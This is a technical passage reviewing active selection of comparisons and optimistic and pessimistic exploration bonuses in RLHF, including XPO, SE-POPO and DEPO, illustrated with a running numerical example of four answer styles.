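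### What sixteen candidates contain

Active selection can pick only from the answers that the generator has written. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) noted this limit for human feedback in general.

If a style makes up a share s of the generator's output, the chance that at least one of N candidates uses it is

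1 − (1 − s)^N

The table applies this to D after the unlucky first batch. The last two columns give the average number of comparisons until D makes up its two-win deficit, if the generator doesn't change. The final column assumes the best case, where the selection rule pairs D with A whenever D is available.

| β | D among 2 answers | D among 16 | D among 100 | Comparisons needed, two random answers | Comparisons needed, best pair of 16 |
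| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 95% | Almost 100% | 60 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 17% | 70% | 440 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 295,000 | 37,000 |

At β = 0.25, selection makes a slow correction fairly quick. At β = 0.1, it is also about eight times as fast as random choice, but the correction still takes 37,000 comparisons. Using 16 candidates instead of two makes a rare style about eight times as likely to appear, whatever the value of β. That gain is much smaller than the effect of lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1, which makes D about 700 times rarer.

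Generating more candidates helps less as β falls. A 50% chance of including at least one D-style answer requires 58 candidates at β = 0.25 and about 41,000 at β = 0.1. No measure of uncertainty can change these numbers, because even a perfect ensemble cannot select a D-style answer when all the candidates are in style A.

Where the candidates come from matters more. If the reference model writes four of the 16, D is available at least 68% of the time however small β is, and in the best case D catches up after about 15 comparisons. It took 40 when the reference model wrote one answer in every pair, without active selection. With the larger pool, raters also don't have to judge the reference model's poor answers when nothing can be learned from them.

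Active selection is also more useful before the generator has narrowed. The table assumes that the generator is fully optimized against the mistaken scores before raters see another answer. In the online method, each batch of 64 comparisons changes the generator only a little. While D still makes up a quarter of the output, 99% of pools of 16 contain it, and the ensemble's uncertainty about D would cause it to be sent to raters many times in the first few batches. D would then have much less time to become rare before new comparisons could correct an early error.

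### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

If the heads share a network whose features don't distinguish D from B, every head must give the two styles the same score. A rule that selects comparisons by the heads' disagreement would then never compare D with B. Mistakes that all raters make have the same effect, since every head learns them.

Disagreement between heads can also be meaningless. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Two heads can therefore give an answer very different scores and still predict the same choices. This is a problem for methods that measure variance in the score of each answer. Infomax, as Asghari and colleagues use it, avoids the problem because it measures variance in the predicted choice, where the constant cancels.

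*RewardUQ* (2026) deals with the constant by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. It also sets out tests for uncertainty estimates, in which each reward model gives a range of plausible scores for every answer and counts as confident about a pair if the two ranges don't overlap. Pairs on which the model is confident and wrong are the most worrying, because active selection will pass over them. The results depended most on the size of the shared network and the model from which its training began. Starting from a network already tuned to predict preferences generally worked better than starting from a general language model, which most earlier studies had done.

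Some methods try to avoid wasting comparisons on pairs that raters disagree on. *AERO* (2026) picks the first answer by Thompson sampling and removes pairs that seem intrinsically ambiguous. It measures ambiguity by averaging the entropy of the heads' predictions. A prediction's entropy is highest when it gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

In the running example, D's true win rate of 60% against A gives an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a maximum of 1, so a strict filter of this kind would discard the comparison that decides which style is best. The measure can also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty it is meant to distinguish. If untrained heads all begin with predictions near 50%, a kind of pair that nobody has compared looks as ambiguous as one on which raters are evenly divided.

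*AERO* also needs fewer labels from the rater. For prompts where it doesn't consult the rater, it picks the pair the ensemble is most confident about and uses the ensemble's own prediction as the label. This works when the prediction is right, but when all the heads share an early error, it adds that error to the training data as if a rater had confirmed it.

### Studies that favour random choice

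Two studies from 2026 found that popular methods of active selection did no better than random choice, or did worse. Both trained generators by direct preference optimisation, without a separate reward model.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested generators with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. In each round, the current generator wrote several answers to every prompt, and a reward model or language model acted as the rater. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the generator took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern language model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

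Active selection did make training more stable for the weakest generator, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness task with one of the reward models, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on general ability tests by 9.55 points, and the result varied greatly between runs because some collapsed. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger generators.

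The method in this study chose prompts on which the generator's answers were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards implied by the generator's own probabilities. A large gap means that the generator already rates one answer much higher, which is nearly the opposite of uncertainty. The method didn't use an ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In the running example, it would pick any available A–D pairs because the mistaken gap is large, but it would miss a smaller mistake. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method and that other kinds might behave differently.

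Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did use an ensemble, and their results are harder to dismiss. For every prompt they collected answers from 30 language models in 12 families, selected one pair and had a large language model judge it. They trained a generator and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for generators and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

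| Selection rule | Generator | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse generators than random choice. The two best rules are new and select pairs for a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best answer according to one random draw from the ensemble with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the uncertainty in both scores. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better generators than 60,000 random ones.

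Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong answers. This works well for finding the best answer, but a generator trained directly on the pair learns little from being pushed toward one good answer and away from another. Random choice and double Thompson sampling both did much better when either of two other training methods replaced direct preference optimisation, but only with large datasets.

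This helps reconcile the study with the large gains that Asghari and colleagues found. In their method, the rater judges the most uncertain pair, which improves the reward model. The generator then trains on that pair and on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so it also gets the large contrasts. When they trained the generator without a reward model, it improved only somewhat on offline training and fell well short of their online method.

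Comparing pairs with large score gaps could also correct D's score, at least at first. While the reward model scores D far below A, DeltaUCB would tend to compare them. Once their scores are similar, it would favour comparing a good style with a bad one, and might never determine which of the good styles is better. The 30 models that wrote the answers never changed, so the study can't show how either rule behaves when the generator's outputs become less varied.

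### Asking a better judge about uncertain pairs

Xu and colleagues offer more favourable evidence for the uncertainty estimate itself. They trained a model to predict the choice between two answers directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. They estimated uncertainty from how far a new pair lay from the training data, rather than from an ensemble. On both benchmarks they tried, the model's predictions were less accurate for pairs with higher estimated uncertainty.

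They then sent the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers. On the harder benchmark, sending 44% of the pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while sending the same number chosen at random raised it to 77.1%. When they trained a generator on the two models' combined judgements, selecting by uncertainty usually did better than random selection, but the differences were small and one of the three tests gave mixed results. They didn't refit the reward model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so this didn't fully test the loop of choosing comparisons and learning from them.

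Uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. On the easier benchmark, an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1 judged 719 pairs took 540 seconds when Xu and colleagues chose the pairs by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they chose them at random. If people also need more time for uncertain pairs, collecting a tenth as many comparisons would save less than 90% of the raters' time.

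## Pushing the generator toward outputs it has not tried

Active selection hardly helps once the generator has almost stopped writing D-style answers. Other methods train the generator to write more answers whose rewards are uncertain.

Most of these methods rely on optimism, a principle from bandit problems. The learner scores each option at the high end of the range that the evidence allows, then picks the highest-scoring one. After a single 50-minute trip, the commuter might think that the river road usually takes anywhere from 20 to 80 minutes. If she is optimistic, she will plan on 20, which beats the motorway's 35, and try the road again. The second trip will either save her time or give her a better estimate of how slow the road is.

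### A bonus for uncertain styles

Developers can add a bonus to the learned reward before they train the generator on it. Suppose each style's bonus in the running example is one standard error of its gap from A. A's reward stays at zero because the other rewards are measured from it. The table shows the result after the first batch and after raters have compared each style with A 20 times, assuming the comparisons turn out typically.

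| Style | Wins against A | Fitted reward | Bonus | Optimistic reward | Share at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first batch | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| B, C and D each, first batch | 1 of 4 | −1.10 | 1.15 | +0.06 | 28% |
| A, later | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15% |
| B and C each, later | 5 of 20 | −1.10 | 0.52 | −0.58 | 0.0004% |
| D, later | 11 of 20 | +0.20 | 0.45 | +0.65 | 99.85% |

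The mistaken reward makes D 59,049 times rarer relative to A, and the bonus makes it about 100,000 times more common, so D ends up slightly more common than A. If the current generator writes both answers in each pair, 9% of pairs compare A with D. It then takes about 110 comparisons, instead of 295,000, to get the ten between A and D that are needed to remove A's lead.

At first the bonus also brings back B and C, because raters have compared all three styles with A equally often. As comparisons accumulate, the bonus shrinks, and B and C disappear again.

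Greedy sampling needs only 40 comparisons here if the reference model writes one answer in each pair, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem. An exploration bonus is more useful when the reference model rarely writes the good kind of answer.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Calculating a standard error for every possible answer is impractical with a large network. *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, whose method has the short name XPO, avoids the calculation by adding one term to direct preference optimisation. In each round, the current generator writes one answer and the reference model writes the other. The next generator π is the one that minimises

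α × sum of log π(ỹ) − sum of log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Both sums run over all the pairs so far, and ỹ is the reference model's answer in each pair. The second sum is ordinary direct preference optimisation, which treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of y. The first sum makes the reference model's answers less probable, and α sets its strength.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show why a term like this amounts to optimism. The reweighting formula gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, where β log Z is the highest penalised reward that any generator can reach. If developers set the zero of the reward so that the reference model's answers average zero, then

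β log Z = −β × average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference model's answers

Lowering the probability of those answers therefore means choosing a reward function under which the generator could improve a lot on the reference model. When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the term favours the one that allows the most improvement.

Suppose the reference model nearly always writes answer E and writes F once in a million times. Almost every early comparison is between two copies of E, which gives no information about F. The second sum is then the same for every generator, while the first is lowest for a generator that avoids E. That generator writes F, and a rater compares F with E. If F keeps losing, the second sum moves the generator back toward E.

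The guarantee applies to the best generator from T rounds. With high probability, its penalised reward falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C × log(NT/δ) × log²T / T)

R is the range of the rewards, V is a bound on the absolute value of β log(π/π_ref), N is the number of candidate generators, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

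The coverability coefficient C is the smallest number for which some distribution of answers exists such that no candidate generator writes any answer more than C times as often as that distribution does. The bound holds even if this distribution is unknown. If E and F are the only possible answers, a distribution split evenly between them gives C = 2, even though a generator that always writes F writes it a million times as often as the reference model does. The bound therefore has no factor that grows exponentially with 1/β, unlike the requirement for purely passive sampling.

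The proof assumes that the candidates include the best generator and that training finds the exact minimum of the objective. The second assumption is hard to meet because the added term can give the objective several local minima. According to the paper, the search will probably get harder as β shrinks.

The running example shows how that search can go wrong. In the simplified generator with one adjustable number per style, the added term changes each number in proportion to the style's current share minus its share under the reference model. After the unlucky first batch at β = 0.1, this difference is +0.75 for A and −0.25 for D, so small training steps would push D down further. XPO would still correct D's score, but only because the reference model keeps writing D-style answers for raters to compare.

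A first experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for answer length, and the same training without the added term scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. According to the paper, repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

### Comparisons that miss the important gap

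If the bonus in the running example were two standard errors instead of one, B, C and D would each score 1.21 after the first batch. At β = 0.1, the generator would then write A only once in about 540,000 answers. If it wrote both answers in each pair, raters would compare B, C and D almost entirely with one another, even though the bonus reflected uncertainty about each one's gap from A. D would win most of these comparisons, and the generator would come to write mostly D. That would be the right result only because D happens to be better than A.

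Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this can do lasting damage. Their first example concerns the online method of Cen and colleagues, in which the current generator produces both answers. There are three possible outputs, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0, and the reference model produces each a third of the time. The bonus measures uncertainty mainly relative to the output with a reward of 1.

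With probability 4/9, neither of the first two answers is the good one. The bonus then favours the two bad outputs, whose gaps from the good one are still unknown, and the good output's probability falls to at most exp(−R/β), where R is the largest reward the model allows. The generator may not write the good output for another exp(R/β)/2 rounds, or about 11,000 at R = 1 and β = 0.1. Overall, there is at least a 16% chance that the generator loses half a point or more in each of those rounds, so its regret grows linearly.

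Having the reference model write the second answer, as XPO does, prevents this failure but allows another. In the second example, the reference model nearly always writes an output with reward 0, and the two good outputs have rewards of R and R − 2. When R is large, both good outputs beat the bad one almost every time, so these comparisons give little information about which good output is better, the weakness that Chen and colleagues criticise. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, the shortfall persists for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with R. Their proof guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 points, so the example is better evidence of slow learning than of serious harm.

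They address this by comparing the current generator's answer with one from the previous generator, and by measuring the bonus relative to the current generator when training the next. In the running example with the large bonus, the previous generator wrote almost only A, and the new one writes B, C and D about equally often. Nearly every pair then gives information about one of the uncertain gaps, and a third of the pairs compare A with D. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing with an explicit confidence bonus, and extends it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

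Li and Yan prove that regret under their method grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is √T at β = 0 and about T^0.52 at β = 0.1. The bound has no exponential factors, but it grows with the square of the number of possible outputs. This growth matters little when there are four styles to choose from, but it makes the bound useless for text unless the answers can be grouped into a small number of kinds. The analysis does not cover prompts.

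### Does the bonus favour familiar answers?

Some methods set the exploration bonus to the highest penalised reward that a generator could reach. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that under the usual KL penalty, this bonus has no effect on the trained generator.

Comparisons don't fix the zero of the reward, so developers can subtract β log Z from every reward for a prompt. This makes the highest penalised reward zero for every reward function, so using it as a bonus can't favour one function over another. The paper includes the method of Cen and colleagues in this criticism, but they had already dealt with the ambiguity by fixing the average reward of a chosen set of answers at zero. Under that condition, the bonus does depend on the generator, as the formula for β log Z shows.

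The criticism is more convincing for some other penalties. When developers reverse the direction of the KL divergence, the bonus becomes the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference model's answers. That average is highest when the generator matches the reference model, so the bonus pulls the generator back toward answers it could already write easily.

The proposed correction makes the bonus depend on the reference model's probabilities, so that it pushes the generator hardest toward answers the reference model rarely writes. In the paper's experiments, the corrected bonus generally did better than repeated training with no bonus, and its best version also beat several earlier optimistic methods.

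But a rare answer isn't necessarily one that raters have seldom compared. The reference model in the running example writes all four styles equally often, so a bonus based on it would be the same for A and D. Under the paper's method, developers can instead base the bonus on earlier versions of the generator, and it would then favor D once those versions had stopped writing it.

### Rewarding a high chance of winning

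Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, applies optimism to the predicted chance of winning. It favours reward functions under which the generator would often beat the sampler, a second model that writes the other answer in each pair. A win probability can't exceed 1, so assuming that an answer is 20 points better than the sampler's gives hardly any more bonus than assuming it is 10 points better.

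The first stage uses the reference model as the sampler. Each later stage restarts training with the previous stage's generator as the sampler. Training with even a poor sampler can make the generator somewhat better than that sampler, so several stages can cover a large range of rewards. If an answer's reward is at most one point higher than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, where R is the reward range.

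This makes the number of comparisons grow by a factor of R⁷ instead of exponentially in R. At R = 10 that factor is 10 million, while XPO's factor is e^(4R), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Neither number is an estimate of how many comparisons a real system would need. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

Calculating the full bonus requires generating new answers during every update, which was too slow for the researchers. They dropped the part that needs new answers and kept a term that lowers the probability of the sampler's answers, much as XPO lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. Models trained with either method wrote slightly longer answers than models trained without a bonus, and Chen and colleagues think this term encourages length.

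They also compared samplers without any bonus. After three rounds, the generator's win rate over the initial model was 91.2% when recent generators wrote both answers and 89.4% when the initial model wrote one. They report that the first arrangement also gave higher average rewards, but their table shows the opposite for the third round. Two entries in the table are probably swapped, since the higher figure matches the main result for ordinary training.

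### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The method closest to the numerical example is DEPO, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It gives each pair of answers a bonus of

b = γ√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Here ψ is the difference between the two answers' features, and V is the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The bonus is the coverage term from the theory of reward models, scaled by γ, so it is larger for kinds of pairs that raters have rarely compared.

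The features come from the internal activations of a frozen language model, averaged over the answer and compressed to 512 numbers. If D differs from A in these features and raters have compared few pairs of answers that differ in that way, D gets a large bonus.

The version used in the experiments is less direct because it sums over pairs that raters have already seen. The term for each pair is σ(β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b), where y′ is the sampler's answer. Since b is fixed for a recorded pair, it affects training only through the slope of the logistic function, which is steepest at zero. A moderate b strengthens the push toward an answer that training has made rarer and weakens the push toward one that has become more common. The term can help bring back a style that has appeared in the data, but it does not directly push the generator toward one that has never appeared.

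All the methods in the next table started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained for three rounds, except in the coding test, which started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model. POPO is the procedure that SE-POPO repeats in each stage. The first two rows use the same judge as training, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a different one.

| Test | No bonus | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
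| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate, other prompts | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| Coding problems solved, easy | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Coding problems solved, medium | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Coding problems solved, hard | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
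| Breadth of the comparisons (maximum 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Chen and colleagues' own results for the first three columns are nearly the same. Win rates rise by at most 1.6 points over training without a bonus. The gains are larger on AlpacaEval 2, where DEPO gains 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues consider such tests less informative because the judge differs from the one used in training, but a different judge also makes it less likely that the gain comes from exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

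In the coding test, programs passed or failed their test cases, so the results did not depend on raters' preferences. DEPO's advantage in this test is clearest on the easy and medium problems, though the paper gives no error ranges for those results.

The last row measures how evenly the compared pairs spread across the 512 features. All three bonuses spread the comparisons somewhat more evenly, as intended. None of these experiments recorded which kinds of answer disappeared early and later returned.

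On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, every method scored lower after the second round than after the first. The score fell by 2.1 points without an exploration bonus and by only 0.6 with DEPO's bonus, so the bonus can't be the main cause, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration can do temporary harm.

Doubling the bonus's weight lowered DEPO's win rate on the second set of prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, which is lower than with no bonus. Cutting the weight to a tenth of its original value also lowered the win rate, to 90.2%. A very weak bonus should give about the same result as none, so some of this variation is probably noise.

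### Pessimism when no more comparisons will come

Optimism helps only if raters can correct the guess with new comparisons. With a fixed set of comparisons, an overrated answer will stay overrated, and the generator will learn to write it. The opposite rule, pessimism, scores each answer at the low end of its plausible range. Cen and colleagues' method can implement either rule, since changing the sign of its added term makes it favour reward functions that predict little improvement.

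Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give a pessimistic method that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It keeps every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then scores each generator by its worst result across these functions and all rival generators, and picks the generator with the highest score. The loss falls as 1/√n with n comparisons, provided the data cover the best generator's answers well.

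Language models rarely meet that condition. Ye and colleagues note that in Bai and colleagues' training runs at Anthropic, the generator's answers became on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the initial model. Pessimism can keep a generator from relying on unsupported scores, but it can't help the generator find good answers that are missing from the data.

Developers can use both rules in one system, because collecting data and choosing what to release are separate decisions. The table shows both rules applied to D, with one standard error added or subtracted. A scores zero throughout.

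| Comparisons of A and D | Wins for D | Fitted reward | Score for collecting data | Score for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | −1.10 | +0.06 | −2.25 |
| 20 | 11 | +0.20 | +0.65 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 59 | +0.36 | +0.57 | +0.16 |

The optimistic score stays above zero, so raters keep seeing D. The pessimistic score rises above zero only in the last row, so users keep getting A until the evidence for D is fairly strong. A developer who used the pessimistic score for both decisions would never collect the later comparisons. Using the optimistic score for both would give users B- and C-style answers after the first batch.

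Ye and colleagues' online method also uses separate generators for exploration and release. The main generator, the only one released, greedily follows the best current estimate of raters' preferences. A second generator, the enhancer, writes the other answer in each pair and is trained to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. Developers could train the main generator on pessimistic scores instead, without changing the enhancer.

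The experiment used a simpler rule instead of the enhancer. The main generator wrote four answers, and a preference model picked the best. The final generator won 78% of contests against one trained offline. This supports collecting data repeatedly, but it doesn't test exploration, because the rule picked good answers instead of uncertain ones.

### What exploration costs

With the one-standard-error bonus, the generator in the running example uses its two worst styles for 56% of its answers after the first batch, up from 50% before training. Its average true reward is −0.50, compared with −0.45 for the initial generator and about 0 for the greedy one. Raters have to read these answers, and users do too if the same generator serves the public.

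A bonus can also reward nonsense, because raters have seldom compared it with anything. A small β lets the bonus make a rare good style common, but it can do the same for rare gibberish. Suppose the reference model writes a kind of gibberish once in 10,000 answers, and that gibberish has never appeared in a comparison. The reward model scores it 0.5 below A, and it gets a bonus of 2. Gibberish would then make up 99.9% of the next generator's answers at β = 0.1, but less than 0.2% at β = 1.

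Raters would reject gibberish at once. If the reward model generalises from those rejections to all gibberish, a few comparisons are enough to get rid of it. If it doesn't, each new kind of gibberish gets its own novelty bonus, and there are far more ways to write gibberish than to write a good answer.

As a safeguard, Ye and colleagues limit the enhancer's KL divergence from the main generator in their theory, though the limit can be larger where uncertainty is greater. In the running example at β = 0.1, a divergence of 0.35 would let the enhancer raise D from 0.0017% to 5% of its answers. If the main generator wrote A as the other answer in each pair, A's lead would last about 200 comparisons. The same limit would allow a similar share of equally rare gibberish, so it keeps the waste small but does not prevent it.
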